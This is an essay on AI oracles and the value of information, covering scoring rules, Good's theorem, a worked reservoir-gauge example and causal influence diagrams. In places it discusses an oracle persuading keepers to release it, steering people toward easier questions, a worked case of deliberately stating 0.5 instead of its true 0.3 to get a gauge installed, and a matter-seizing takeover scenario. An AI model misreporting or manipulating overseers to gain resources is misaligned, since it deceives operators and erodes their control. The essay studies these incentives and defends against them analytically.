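# Why an accuracy-seeking AI oracle might want data, sensors and experiments

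## Oracles, accuracy and the value of information

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended output is answers to questions. People decide what, if anything, to do about those answers. Most authors have in mind a machine far more capable than any human expert, but a pocket calculator also fits the definition, as an oracle for arithmetic.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki article on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong. People were already arguing over the proposal on the SL4 mailing list by December 2005. In the thread *Re: Passive AI*, one contributor calls the idea of a publicly available oracle "hopelessly naive", since some fool would soon ask it how to build a more dangerous machine, but expects that careful researchers using an oracle in secret could reduce the risk. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong,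 Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined at length an oracle that acts in the world only by answering questions. They reviewed ways of confining it and checking its accuracy, as well as the psychological weaknesses of the people who would talk to it, and cautiously concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an AI free to act.

Bostrom returned to the subject in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 15*, part of a reading guide. The book compares the oracle with the "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims on its own. The case for the oracle is largely practical. Its keepers can confine it by cutting the network, leaving a single text channel and limiting answers to a few words. A genie needs access to the world to carry out commands, and anyone prepared to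 confine one that tightly might as well ask it for a blueprint and inspect that. An oracle's goal can also be fairly simple (answer truthfully, otherwise leave things alone). Bostrom does not claim that the oracle is less powerful, and someone who asks it for step-by-step instructions may get the same result as from a genie.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly confined oracle still affects the world through its answers, and a skilled one might persuade its keepers to give it more control. Another concern is the information the oracle receives. Bostrom suggests that an oracle might work only from designated resources, such as a stored snapshot of the internet and a fixed number of computing steps. But a snapshot is not enough for many questions. It doesn't contain tomorrow's river level or the effect of a drug that nobody has tried, so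 an oracle confined to it will answer such questions less accurately than one with a river gauge or a clinic.

### Why a score for accuracy gives evidence a value

Decision theorists measure the usefulness of evidence by its effect on a choice. The classic source is Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. The value of information is the increase in expected score from making an observation before choosing, not counting the resources the observation uses. A weather report is valuable for deciding whether to carry an umbrella only if it might change the decision, so someone who carries one every day gains nothing from the report.

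*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) defines the value of information as the payoff of the choice that looks best with the information minus the payoff of the choice that looked best without it. (The paper then deducts the information's price.) The lecture notes for *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, give two limits on this value. The expected value is never negative, because at worst the decision maker does what they would have done anyway. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in general form. The expected value also never exceeds the value of perfect information, which removes all uncertainty.

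An oracle chooses what answer to give, so the value of evidence to it depends on the form its answers take. Suppose an oracle can answer only yes or no, earns a point for being right, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the correct answer is yes. An observation that could move this to 70 or 90 per cent is worth nothing, because the oracle will answer yes either way. If the oracle has to state a probability instead, the observation becomes valuable, provided that the best answer always changes with the oracle's belief.

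Strictly proper scoring rules meet that condition. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, and it is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by stating what she believes. In the notation of *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a forecaster who announces the distribution P receives S(P, x) when x happens. If she believes Q, her expected reward is S(P, Q). Strict propriety means that S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P, with equality only when P = Q, so exaggerating or hedging lowers her expected reward.

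The best-known example is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. If the loss were the absolute difference instead, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 would minimize its expected loss by announcing 1, so a measure that looks reasonable would reward false confidence. Armstrong and O'Rourke apply squared error to an oracle that estimates a quantity, such as a share price in three months' time. The oracle's expected score is highest when it states the value it expects.

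Proper scoring rules are much older than the debate about oracles. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed them in the 1970s into a method for assessing probability forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. Propriety is easy to lose, however. Weather forecasters often report a "skill score", which is a forecast's improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this rescaling generally makes a proper score improper, although for the Brier version the gain from misreporting fades as independent forecasts accumulate. A developer who rewarded an oracle with this kind of score could reintroduce a reason to misreport.

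An honest forecast can still be poor. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of a forecast for the highest temperature in Seattle on 4 July that is based only on past local temperatures for that date. It is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, but it often lacks sharpness, meaning that it spreads probability over a wide range of temperatures. Narrowing the range without losing calibration takes evidence about this particular July. A strictly proper scoring rule removes any gain from misreporting, so an oracle scored by one can raise its expected score only by learning more, reasoning better from what it already knows, or controlling the event to make it easier to predict.

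The value of information is an average calculated before anyone looks, so a single true piece of information can still mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.1. One piece of information raises this to 0.4, and a second, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 0.2. A forecaster who stopped at 0.4 would be further from the better-informed 0.2 than one who had never looked. They are concerned that sellers of information may profit by leaving out the correction. For an oracle that gathers its own evidence, the example gives a reason to continue after the first lookup. The accuracy score gives it no reason to stop, so stopping requires a penalty or limit on gathering more.

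The length of time over which an oracle is scored also matters. Armstrong and O'Rourke require that one of their designs be rewarded only for its next answer, because a series of individually harmless answers might together bring about the oracle's release. Bostrom has a related worry that an oracle maximising its accuracy over all future questions would have a reason to manipulate people into asking easier ones. The same reasoning applies to instruments. A weather station that takes a year to build is useless to an oracle scored on one answer due this afternoon. An oracle scored on ten years of answers could gain a great deal from the station, and might even gain by giving a slightly worse answer today if that answer persuaded somebody to build it.

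### From stored data to experiments

Some of the ways an oracle could improve its answers affect the outside world more than others. Reading stored data affects it least and has almost no effect, because the files are already in the machine.

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an AI could never achieve a goal of having no effects on the world, because even a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room. Passivity is therefore a matter of degree, and a designer has to decide which effects count.

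Live web access goes further, because each query sends a message to someone else's computer. Usually this changes nothing important. But suppose an oracle has to forecast how many views a video will have by Friday, and checks the running total by opening the video's page. Each visit may add a view, which would slightly change the number the oracle is trying to predict.

Somebody has to buy a new sensor, install it and keep it running, and its presence may change what it measures. For example, if a camera is installed to record how fast cars take a dangerous bend, drivers who spot it brake. Its readings are accurate, but they don't show how fast cars take the bend when there is no camera, which was the original question.

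An experiment is an act on the world carried out to observe what follows. Suppose an oracle is asked whether a treatment works. It could study the records of patients who happened to receive the treatment, or doctors could give it to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare the halves. The experiment usually settles more because the doctors assign the treatment at random, whereas the treated patients in old records may have differed from the rest to begin with. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same example to discuss grading. Their oracle gives a useful answer about whether a medical treatment will work only if people really do test the treatment on the occasions that determine the oracle's reward. Scoring an oracle for accuracy can therefore require an experiment to supply the correct answer, even before the oracle has requested anything.

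This order ranks kinds of access, and individual cases can be exceptions. A test-tube experiment may affect the world less than a city-wide network of cameras, and a web request that makes a purchase affects it more than a thermometer on a wall.

The most extreme case in the literature comes from LessWrong's article, in which an oracle finds it could answer a question more accurately by turning all matter outside its box into computing hardware, killing everything alive. The oracle would gain computing power, which helps it make more of its evidence but is not itself evidence. The scenario also assumes that the system chooses its actions for the sake of accuracy, can act on an enormous scale and faces no penalty for the means it uses. If any one of these assumptions fails, the conclusion no longer follows.

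### Benefiting, acting and asking

Consider an oracle that forecasts floods for a town and has no gauge on the river upstream. Three statements about it are easy to run together:

- The oracle would score better with readings from a gauge.
- The oracle acts to obtain the readings, for instance by searching the river authority's website or ordering a gauge.
- The oracle asks its operators for the readings.

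According to decision theory, the readings would improve the oracle's expected score, as long as they are relevant to floods and the oracle can use them. The same is true even of things that have no aims and do not seek data. A printed table of flood frequencies, for example, would also score better if someone revised it with new measurements.

We can't conclude that the oracle will act to obtain the readings unless it chooses its actions for the sake of its score. Even then, some available action must provide the readings, and the expected gain must outweigh what the oracle gives up to get them. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay gives an early argument that a powerful oracle would meet the first condition, which is the main one. Yudkowsky argues that correct answers are a tiny fraction of all possible outputs, so something has to steer the system towards them, and a goal of answering questions must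 therefore bring with it a subgoal of "acquiring necessary information". He compares this to a person who is asked the time and says "7:30". The reply seems to involve no goal, but the person had to buy a watch and turn their head to look at it.

The argument makes a good case that accurate answers need a great deal of selection somewhere, but it is less convincing about where. Engineers may have done the selecting when they chose the data, or a training process may have done it before the oracle answered any questions, and neither would produce a system that seeks out sensors. LessWrong's article reports a taxonomy that Luke Muehlhauser published from a draft by Daniel Dewey. It includes oracles of this sort, which are question-answerers and predictors that compute an output from an input and have no goals. It also records a concern that predictors might show goal-seeking behaviour anyway.

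Yudkowsky's step resembles the wider thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test that thesis on agents with randomly selected desires and finds, among other things, a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. The argument about the oracle depends on a weaker claim than the general thesis, because we know the oracle's goal is accuracy, and evidence is plainly useful for that goal.

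Whether a trained model chooses its outputs in order to score well is a separate question. Readers of Bostrom's book discussed part of this question under *Superintelligence 16*, asking whether a strong enough search process already amounts to a goal.

A request is an explicit demand by a system for data, a tool, a measurement or an experiment. An oracle in a sealed box can only produce words, so a request is its most direct way of obtaining anything. With a web browser, the flood forecaster can look up the river authority's figures without making a request to its operators. Requests can also come from systems with nothing to gain. An online form that displays "enter your postcode" demands data, and a language model may ask for details because the people whose writing it learned from did so. Conversely, an oracle that stood to gain a great deal might never ask, perhaps because its developers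 rewarded final answers and gave it no way to ask questions. Counting requests is a poor way to measure what information is worth to a system. But requests have one advantage over silent lookups for the operators, who can read them, find out what the gauge would cost, and refuse.

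## A forecaster that can pay for a sensor

Suppose a water company asks an oracle every Monday whether its reservoir will overflow that week. The oracle uses the season and the weather forecast to estimate a probability of 0.3. It can also pay for readings from a gauge on the river above the reservoir. We can use this example to work out what a gauge is worth to an oracle scored on accuracy, and when such an oracle would do better without one.

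Without a gauge, the best answer under Brier loss is 0.3. The loss is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if the reservoir overflows and 0.3² = 0.09 if it does not, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. In general, if the probability of overflow is p, the expected loss from answering p is p × (1 − p).

Suppose the gauge reads either high or low and is right 80 per cent of the time, both in weeks with an overflow and in weeks without one. It reads high if the reservoir is going to overflow and the gauge is right (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24), or if the reservoir is not going to overflow and the gauge is wrong (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). A high reading therefore has a probability of 0.38, and the probability of overflow after one is 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 0.632. A low reading has a probability of 0.62. The probability of a low reading followed by an overflow is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the probability of overflow after a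 low reading is 0.06 ÷ 0.62 = 0.097.

| Reading | Probability of the reading | Probability of overflow afterwards | Expected Brier loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.38 | 0.632 | 0.632 × 0.368 = 0.2327 |
| Low | 0.62 | 0.097 | 0.097 × 0.903 = 0.0874 |

The average loss with the gauge is 0.38 × 0.2327 + 0.62 × 0.0874 = 0.143. The gauge is therefore worth 0.21 − 0.143 = 0.067 on each question. A high reading leaves the oracle less sure than before, because 0.632 is closer to 0.5 than 0.3 is. The gauge still lowers the average loss because low readings are more common and remove much more doubt than high readings add.

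The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by −log₂ of the probability she gave to whatever happened, so her expected loss is her uncertainty in bits. At a probability of 0.3, this is 0.881 bits. A high gauge reading raises it to 0.949 bits and a low one lowers it to 0.459. The average is 0.645, so the gauge reduces her expected loss by 0.881 − 0.645 = 0.236 bits. Under this score, the value of information equals the expected information gain.

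A worse gauge might be right only 65 per cent of the time. A high reading then has a probability of 0.195 + 0.245 = 0.44 and raises the probability of overflow to 0.195 ÷ 0.44 = 0.443. A low reading has a probability of 0.56 and lowers it to 0.105 ÷ 0.56 = 0.188. The expected Brier loss is 0.44 × 0.2468 + 0.56 × 0.1523 = 0.194, so the gauge is worth 0.016. If the oracle instead earns a point for a correct yes or no, the same gauge is worth nothing, because 0.443 and 0.188 are both below 0.5 and the oracle answers no after either reading, as it would at 0.3 without the gauge. The 80 per cent gauge changes the answer to yes after a high reading, which raises the chance of being right from 70 to 80 per cent.

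Benjamin Levinstein describes a link between scores and decisions that helps explain the difference. Under some natural assumptions, averaging the losses from the good and bad decisions someone might base on a probability gives a proper scoring rule. Suppose a farmer below the reservoir moves her sheep if the probability of overflow reaches 0.4, and a town closes its riverside road at 0.5. A high reading from the 65 per cent gauge gets the sheep moved but leaves the road open. Brier loss is, up to a constant factor, the average loss over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, if a person with threshold t loses t by acting needlessly and 1 − t by failing to act when needed. Right-or-wrong scoring counts only the threshold at 0.5.

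### Why free evidence cannot lower the expected score

Both gauges had a value of zero or more under every score. Good proved in 1967 that this always happens in decisions, provided that the evidence is free and a few other conditions hold. He was answering the question of why a rational person should look for evidence. That needs an argument because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* explains, a person can have perfectly consistent probabilities and revise them correctly whenever evidence turns up, without ever looking for any.

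Someone who decides before seeing the sensor's reading has to pick the single act that does best on average over all the possible readings. If they look first, they can pick the best act for each reading, which at worst is the same act every time. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, puts this as the fact that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

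In the version for accuracy, the oracle chooses a probability to state instead of an act. Suppose it has the 80 per cent gauge but ignores it and keeps saying 0.3. The expected loss of this answer is 0.343 after a high reading and 0.129 after a low one. The average is 0.38 × 0.343 + 0.62 × 0.129 = 0.21, the same as the loss without a gauge, so the oracle loses nothing by having a gauge and ignoring it. It can do better by stating what it believes after each reading, which is 0.632 after a high one and 0.097 after a low one. A proper scoring rule guarantees that, after either reading, the expected loss of the revised answer is no greater than that of saying 0.3, so its average loss is no greater either.

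In symbols, S(P, Q) is again the expected reward for announcing P while believing Q. Let Q be the oracle's belief before looking and Qₖ its belief after reading k, which has probability wₖ. Then

Σ wₖ S(Qₖ, Qₖ) ≥ Σ wₖ S(Q, Qₖ) = S(Q, Q).

The inequality follows from applying propriety to each reading. The equality holds because the revised beliefs average to the original belief (0.38 × 0.632 + 0.62 × 0.097 = 0.3) and the expected reward for a fixed announcement is linear in the belief. If the rule is strictly proper, the gain is positive whenever some possible reading would change the oracle's belief. Under Brier loss, the gain equals the average squared change in the forecast, which here is 0.38 × 0.332² + 0.62 × 0.203² = 0.067.

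Graham Oddie published a proof of this kind in 1997, for proper scoring rules and agents who revise their beliefs by conditionalization (adopting the probabilities they previously held conditional on the evidence). Dennis Lindley had shown in 1956 that the expected information gain from an experiment is never negative, which covers the logarithmic score. Myrvold's *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning* (2010) derives the result for both practical and purely epistemic value from a requirement that how an agent values states of belief remain stable over time.

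The idea is older than these proofs. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reports that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s, on two manuscript pages that he never published, and that L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as a neglected forerunner.

The evidence can be uncertain. Suppose fog hides half the gauge, and the camera picture only makes the oracle more inclined to think the river is high. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds if the oracle now trusts the beliefs it expects to form. This means that if it supposes it will later give an overflow a probability of 0.6, then under that supposition it must now give an overflow a probability of 0.6. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to another method of updating, which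 represents uncertain evidence as likelihood ratios, the factors by which the evidence favours one hypothesis over another.

### Where the guarantee fails

The most obvious condition is that the evidence is free. If the 80 per cent gauge costs 0.05 per question, in the same units as the score, the oracle makes a net gain of 0.017 by using it. A second gauge of the same quality, with errors independent of the first one's, would lower the expected loss by only 0.039, from 0.143 to 0.103. That is less than the price, so the oracle should stop at one gauge. If gauges were free, it would have reason to keep adding them indefinitely, for smaller and smaller gains.

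Costs can also make information valuable even when it reveals nothing about the answer by itself. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a construction in which an archive has four addresses, each holding a random bit, and the answer is the bit at one of them. Knowing the right address reveals nothing about the bit stored there, but it cuts the expected number of paid lookups from 2.5 to 1. For someone who can afford only one lookup, it lowers the chance of error from 3/8 to zero. Similarly, the water company's oracle might benefit from having the phone number of the man who reads the gauge.

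Even free evidence can do harm if the oracle handles it badly. Suppose it ignores its prior and relies only on the weaker gauge, forecasting 0.65 after a high reading and 0.35 after a low one. Its expected loss is 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² = 0.2275, which is worse than the 0.21 it would have without a gauge. Good's proof assumes that the decision maker will respond correctly to the evidence and knows this. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless. He doesn't trust the belief he would form, so he has good reason not to listen.

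For language models this is a practical problem. Lin and colleagues tested two of them on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations. The models answered either from the complete conversation or from a short saved summary together with passages retrieved for the question. DeepSeek Flash scored 0.535 with the complete conversation and 0.552 with the summary and passages, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.538 and 0.590. The summary and passages did better overall because of the benchmark's adversarial questions. On the 1,540 answerable questions, the complete conversation did slightly better, and on another benchmark, LongMemEval-S, it did better for both models. The extra evidence often helped these models, but an operator can't assume that more true information will improve a given model's answers.

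Thinking about evidence also takes time, and a forecast of an overflow is useless once the overflow has happened. Skyrms describes an agent that can always postpone a decision and always has more free information to take in. If it never turns down free information, it never decides. The theorem compares deciding now with looking and then deciding, so it does not support a policy of never deciding.

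Another assumption is that the oracle has exact probabilities. Some philosophers think that a rational agent with little evidence should have a range of probabilities instead. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not carry over to such agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. In the reservoir example, suppose the oracle is sure of its 0.3, but the gauge may have its wires crossed, so that its reliability could be anything from 20 to 80 per cent. After either a high or a low reading, the probability of overflow could be anything from 0.097 to 0.632. If the oracle follows the cautious rule of choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case expected loss, it will say 0.5 after either reading, for an expected loss of 0.25. Without the gauge it would have said 0.3, for an expected loss of 0.21. Such an oracle would do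 better to refuse a free gauge, or even to pay a little to avoid it.

The example depends on how the oracle plans ahead. If it could commit on Monday to saying 0.3 whatever the gauge showed, the gauge would do no harm. Bradley and Steele acknowledge that their result rests on a disputed view about how to treat a series of choices, and they defend that view. An oracle with exact probabilities for the gauge's reliability avoids the problem because it averages over the possibilities. If those probabilities were symmetrical around 50 per cent reliability, it would keep saying 0.3.

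Someone with an interest in the answer may also choose the evidence. Suppose a company that sells flood barriers owns the 80 per cent gauge. It takes five independent readings a week and passes on one high reading if it has any, and a low one otherwise. An oracle that treats this as an ordinary reading will have an expected loss of 0.231, so again it would be better off with nothing. Once the oracle knows how the company chooses the reading, it can allow for the selection, and the theorem applies again. A high reading then raises the probability of an overflow only to 0.389, while a low reading almost rules one out. The expected loss falls to 0.183, and the evidence is worth 0.027.

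Payment by results doesn't stop a seller from doing this. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which one piece of information misleads until a second puts it in context. If the seller is paid by how much the forecaster's logarithmic score improves, and the event happens, the seller earns two bits for the first piece alone but only one for both together.

Finally, observing something must not change it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. At the reservoir, suppose that installing the 65 per cent gauge means digging up part of the bank, which raises the chance of an overflow to 0.5. The oracle's expected loss with the gauge is then 0.2275, compared with 0.21 if the gauge had not been installed. If the workers instead clear the spillway while they are there, and the chance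 of an overflow falls to 0.1, the expected loss drops to 0.09 even if the gauge never works. The oracle would then gain from making the outcome more predictable, without receiving any evidence.

Stranger exceptions arise when someone has predicted what the decision maker will do. In Newcomb's problem, you can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good an outcome they are evidence for, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Now suppose the predictor offers to let you look inside first, and she predicts people who get this offer just as well. Skyrms expects an evidential decision theorist to decline, because anyone who looked would take both boxes whatever they saw,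 which is evidence that the opaque box is probably empty. Skyrms argues that the theorem still holds in causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would cause.

Schwarz disagrees and offers counterexamples to the causal version too. In one, a psychologist has put a dollar into whichever of two boxes she thinks you would pick. A friend who saw her do it slips you a note naming the box, and the note is 90 per cent reliable. You can expect a dollar if you leave the note unread, but only 90 cents if you read and follow it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, advise making your act depend on the answer to a question, rather than following the slogan "look before you leap". They conclude that looking first is rational only when it is a way of making your act depend on the answer.

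These cases could matter when an outcome depends on people who try to predict what the forecaster will do. For example, if the company's staff skip their inspection of the spillway in weeks when they expect the oracle to consult the gauge, the chance of an overflow will depend on their guess about the oracle. The cases have little bearing on forecasts of the river alone, because its flow doesn't depend on such guesses.

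### How many questions it takes to pay for an instrument

So far the oracle has given up some score for each question on which it used the gauge. But most instruments cost a lot to install and very little to run. Suppose the oracle gives up 5 units of score to install the 80 per cent gauge and nothing to run it. The gauge improves the score by 0.067 per question, so it takes 75 questions to make up for the installation. An oracle that expects to answer the Monday question for a year should do without the gauge, but one that expects to answer it for two years should install the gauge on the first day. With the same installation charge, the 65 per cent gauge would take 311 questions, or about six years, and a perfect gauge, which improves the score by 0.21 per question, would take 24.

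The break-even point also depends on how much the oracle cares about later questions. If each question counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the gauge takes 135 questions to break even. At 2 per cent less, it never breaks even, because all future savings add up to only 0.067 ÷ 0.02 = 3.4 units.

Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in the number of tokens (pieces of text) that language models use to prepare evidence. For LoCoMo, a model wrote one summary for each of the ten conversations and reused them across 1,986 questions, which added about 158 input tokens per question. LongMemEval-S has only one question for each history, so writing the summary used about 113,740 input tokens for a single answer, already as many as it took to read the whole history.

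### Saying 0.5 to get a gauge

A long horizon can also give the oracle a reason to misreport. Suppose the company pays for the gauge and decides whether to install it. The company reasonably assumes that a gauge is most useful where the oracle is least sure, so it will install one only if the oracle answers 0.5. The gauge would be ready for the next question.

The oracle believes 0.3. If it says 0.5, its loss will be 0.25 whatever happens, which is 0.04 more than the 0.21 it expects from an honest answer. But the gauge then reduces its expected loss by 0.067 on every later question, so a single later question more than offsets the misreport. Over the 51 remaining Mondays, the net gain is about 3.4 units. A stricter company would not necessarily be safer. If the company installed the gauge only when the oracle forecast an overflow with certainty, saying 1 would add 0.7² = 0.49 to the oracle's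 expected loss, and eight later questions would offset that.

This example is hypothetical. Strictly proper scoring rules still reward honesty on the question being answered, but they don't account for how the answer affects the evidence available for the next one. An oracle gains from the misreport only if it chooses its answers to raise its total score, knows how the company decides and has more questions to come.

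Philosophers have argued about a similar trade-off for decades. In Richard Fumerton's example, as retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with no evidence that God exists comes to believe it to improve their chance of a large grant from a religious funding agency. The grant would lead to many more true beliefs than they could otherwise have. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, uses a case like this against theories that explain what we ought to believe by the value of having true beliefs. Berker argues that these theories imply the person's belief is justified, when it plainly isn't. In Berker's view, it is never defensible to give up accuracy about one proposition for the sake of accuracy about others.

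Hilary Greaves published a more fanciful case the same year. Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten will come out with a probability of one half. If she is certain that no child is there, all ten will come out. Under Brier loss, the false belief adds 1 to her loss but removes an expected loss of 0.25 for each of the ten children, or 2.5 in total. Like the scientist, Emily gives up accuracy on one belief to gain more on others. But the scientist gains it through money that pays for research and so produces evidence, while Emily gets no new evidence about the children and only makes their behaviour predictable.

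One reply is that a belief's justification depends on how it was formed, not on what it leads to. In *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology*, Wrenn imagines Carrie, an atheist chemist who needs such a grant and lies too badly to fake faith, so she must actually believe in God to get it. If she reconsiders the arguments about God with an open mind and they persuade her, her belief may well be justified. If she listens constantly to evangelical radio because she knows she will come to believe anything she hears often enough, her belief is unjustified, because that is an unreliable way of forming beliefs. Her later discoveries in chemistry are irrelevant in both cases. This kind of theory still explains justification by the value of truth, but it evaluates methods of forming beliefs rather than individual beliefs.

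Methods that produce many beliefs at once are a problem for this reply. Wrenn adapts another of Berker's cases, in which a quirk of Debbie's mind makes her believe that any number she wonders about is not prime, and at the same time gives her 99 true beliefs about other numbers. At least 99 per cent of the beliefs this method produces are true, but it is useless for the question she asked. Wrenn responds by measuring a method's reliability over the range of problems it is meant to solve. A company that judged its oracle by average accuracy over a large batch of mostly easy questions would likewise need to check that the batch reflected the problems the oracle was meant to solve.

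Other philosophers accept that the trade can be right and try to explain why it seems wrong. Philosophers also disagree about whether a theory that ignores a belief's later effects counts as a theory about good consequences.

None of these replies denies that the trade would bring in more truths. The disagreement is over whether the scientist's belief is justified, which a scoring system doesn't measure. If the score is a total over many questions, saying 0.5 raises it. The oracle is also in an easier position than Carrie, because she has to change what she believes, while the oracle can keep believing 0.3 and say 0.5.

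The replies suggest scoring each answer only on its own accuracy, with no credit for what follows. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle that is rewarded only for its next answer works this way. Saying 0.5 would worsen its score by 0.04 with no benefit, because the gauge would come too late to improve that answer. For the same reason, it would have no incentive to seek the gauge even when the company would be glad to install one.

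The company could keep the longer horizon and decide about the gauge without looking at the forecast, for example by working out that a river with a 0.3 chance of overflow in a typical week is worth measuring. It could also let the oracle request a gauge. The oracle could easily exaggerate its request, since no scoring rule penalises that, but the company can deduct the 5 units from the oracle's score for each request it grants. An oracle with fewer than 75 questions ahead would then have no reason to ask. To set the deduction, the company has to decide how many points of accuracy the money for a gauge is worth.

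## A question-answering system drawn as a causal diagram

A gauge above the reservoir and a cleared spillway both raise the oracle's score, so the water company can't tell from the score whether the oracle has gained evidence or made an overflow less likely. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, offer a way to distinguish these two effects. They draw a system and its surroundings as a graph, and work out from the arrows which variables the system could gain from observing and which it could gain from changing. Researchers still use such graphs, for instance in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

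### How to read the graph

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects that also marks a system's decisions, its observations and the source of its score. Each node is a variable, and the arrows between nodes never form a loop. An arrow from rain to river level means that rain directly affects the level, so changing the rain would change the level, but not the reverse. The system chooses the value of each decision node and aims to maximize the total of the utility nodes. All other nodes are chance nodes. An arrow into a decision node, called an information arrow, means that the system knows the variable at the arrow's start when it decides.

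The running example in the 2019 paper is a machine-learning system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. The best intake depends on how physically active the person is, which the system can't measure, but it receives a step count from a fitness tracker. The arrows therefore run from activity to step count and fitness, from step count to the recommendation, and from the recommendation to fitness. The system also receives an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker calculates from the step count alone.

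The arrows don't show how strongly one variable affects another. That depends on the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes, which have to be specified separately, and many sets of probabilities fit the same graph. The theorems are about whether any of these sets would give the system an incentive.

Influence travels only along the arrows, but information can also travel against them, as when wet ground is evidence of rain. Three patterns determine whether it gets through:

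- In a chain, such as activity → step count → distance estimate, the middle variable blocks the path once you know it. Someone who has the step count learns nothing more about activity from the distance estimate.
- In a fork, such as step count ← activity → fitness, the step count is evidence about fitness until you know the activity.
- In a collider, such as burglar → alarm ← earthquake, the two causes tell you nothing about each other until you hear the alarm. After that, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

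Two variables are "d-connected" if at least one path between them is open under these rules, and "d-separated" if every path is blocked. Given what is already known, d-separated variables are independent under every set of probabilities that fits the graph, while d-connected variables are dependent under at least one.

### What the fitness system could gain from observing or changing

By the paper's definition, a system has an incentive to observe a variable if the variable has a positive value of information. This is possible under the graph exactly when, given the decision and the system's other observations, the variable is d-connected to a utility node that the decision can affect. The definition applies only to variables that the decision doesn't influence. For example, the system can't observe the person's fitness next month before making the recommendation that helps determine it.

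The step count passes this test because it is evidence of activity, which affects fitness. The distance estimate fails because the system already has the step count. Activity itself also passes, although the system has no access to it. Everitt and colleagues say that such an incentive will often lead the system to infer the variable, in this case by estimating activity from steps. If the diagram leaves out some of the system's options, the system may instead find a way to observe the variable directly. They compare this to a poker player peeking at an opponent's hand and a company commissioning more market research. An oracle's request for a gauge is also an attempt at direct observation, much closer to the market research than to the peeking.

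The second criterion is about changing a variable. Earlier decision theorists had pictured a wizard who offers to control a variable on the decision maker's behalf, and asked how much the decision maker should pay. If the answer is more than nothing, Everitt and colleagues say there is an "intervention incentive" on the variable. Applying the criterion to a graph starts with deleting the information arrows from observations that fail the first criterion. The graph permits an intervention incentive if the remaining arrows form a path from the variable to a utility node, all pointing forward along it, and rules one out otherwise.

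Physical activity affects fitness directly. More exercise makes the person fitter even if the recommendation stays the same, so the system has an incentive for direct control of activity. The tracker's firmware affects fitness only through the step count and the recommendation, since a more accurate step count allows a better recommendation. Because this path passes through the system's own decision, the incentive is for information rather than direct control. Changing the distance estimate would have no value, because its only path to fitness began with an arrow that the first step deleted.

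Some changes do both. If the person hired a coach who walked with them and counted their steps, the system would get a better count and the person would get more exercise.

The wizard would help the system by making the step count follow the person's activity more closely, but not by fixing it at 8,000 every day. So an incentive for information is an incentive to change how an instrument responds to the world, and gives no reason to force it to show a particular number.

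Observing a variable can be useful when changing it is not, and vice versa. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise that the tracker may have missed, particularly if its owner takes it off at the gym, but dirtying the clothes does not make the owner fitter. A more skilled designer would have produced a better tracker, but learning about the designer adds nothing if the system already knows exactly what firmware it has.

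### When the answer changes the facts

Everitt and colleagues then draw a question-answering system. It receives a query and gives an answer, which people read and act on. The reward depends on the query, the answer and the state of the world when the answer is checked. The graph has arrows from the answer to the world state and from the world state to the reward.

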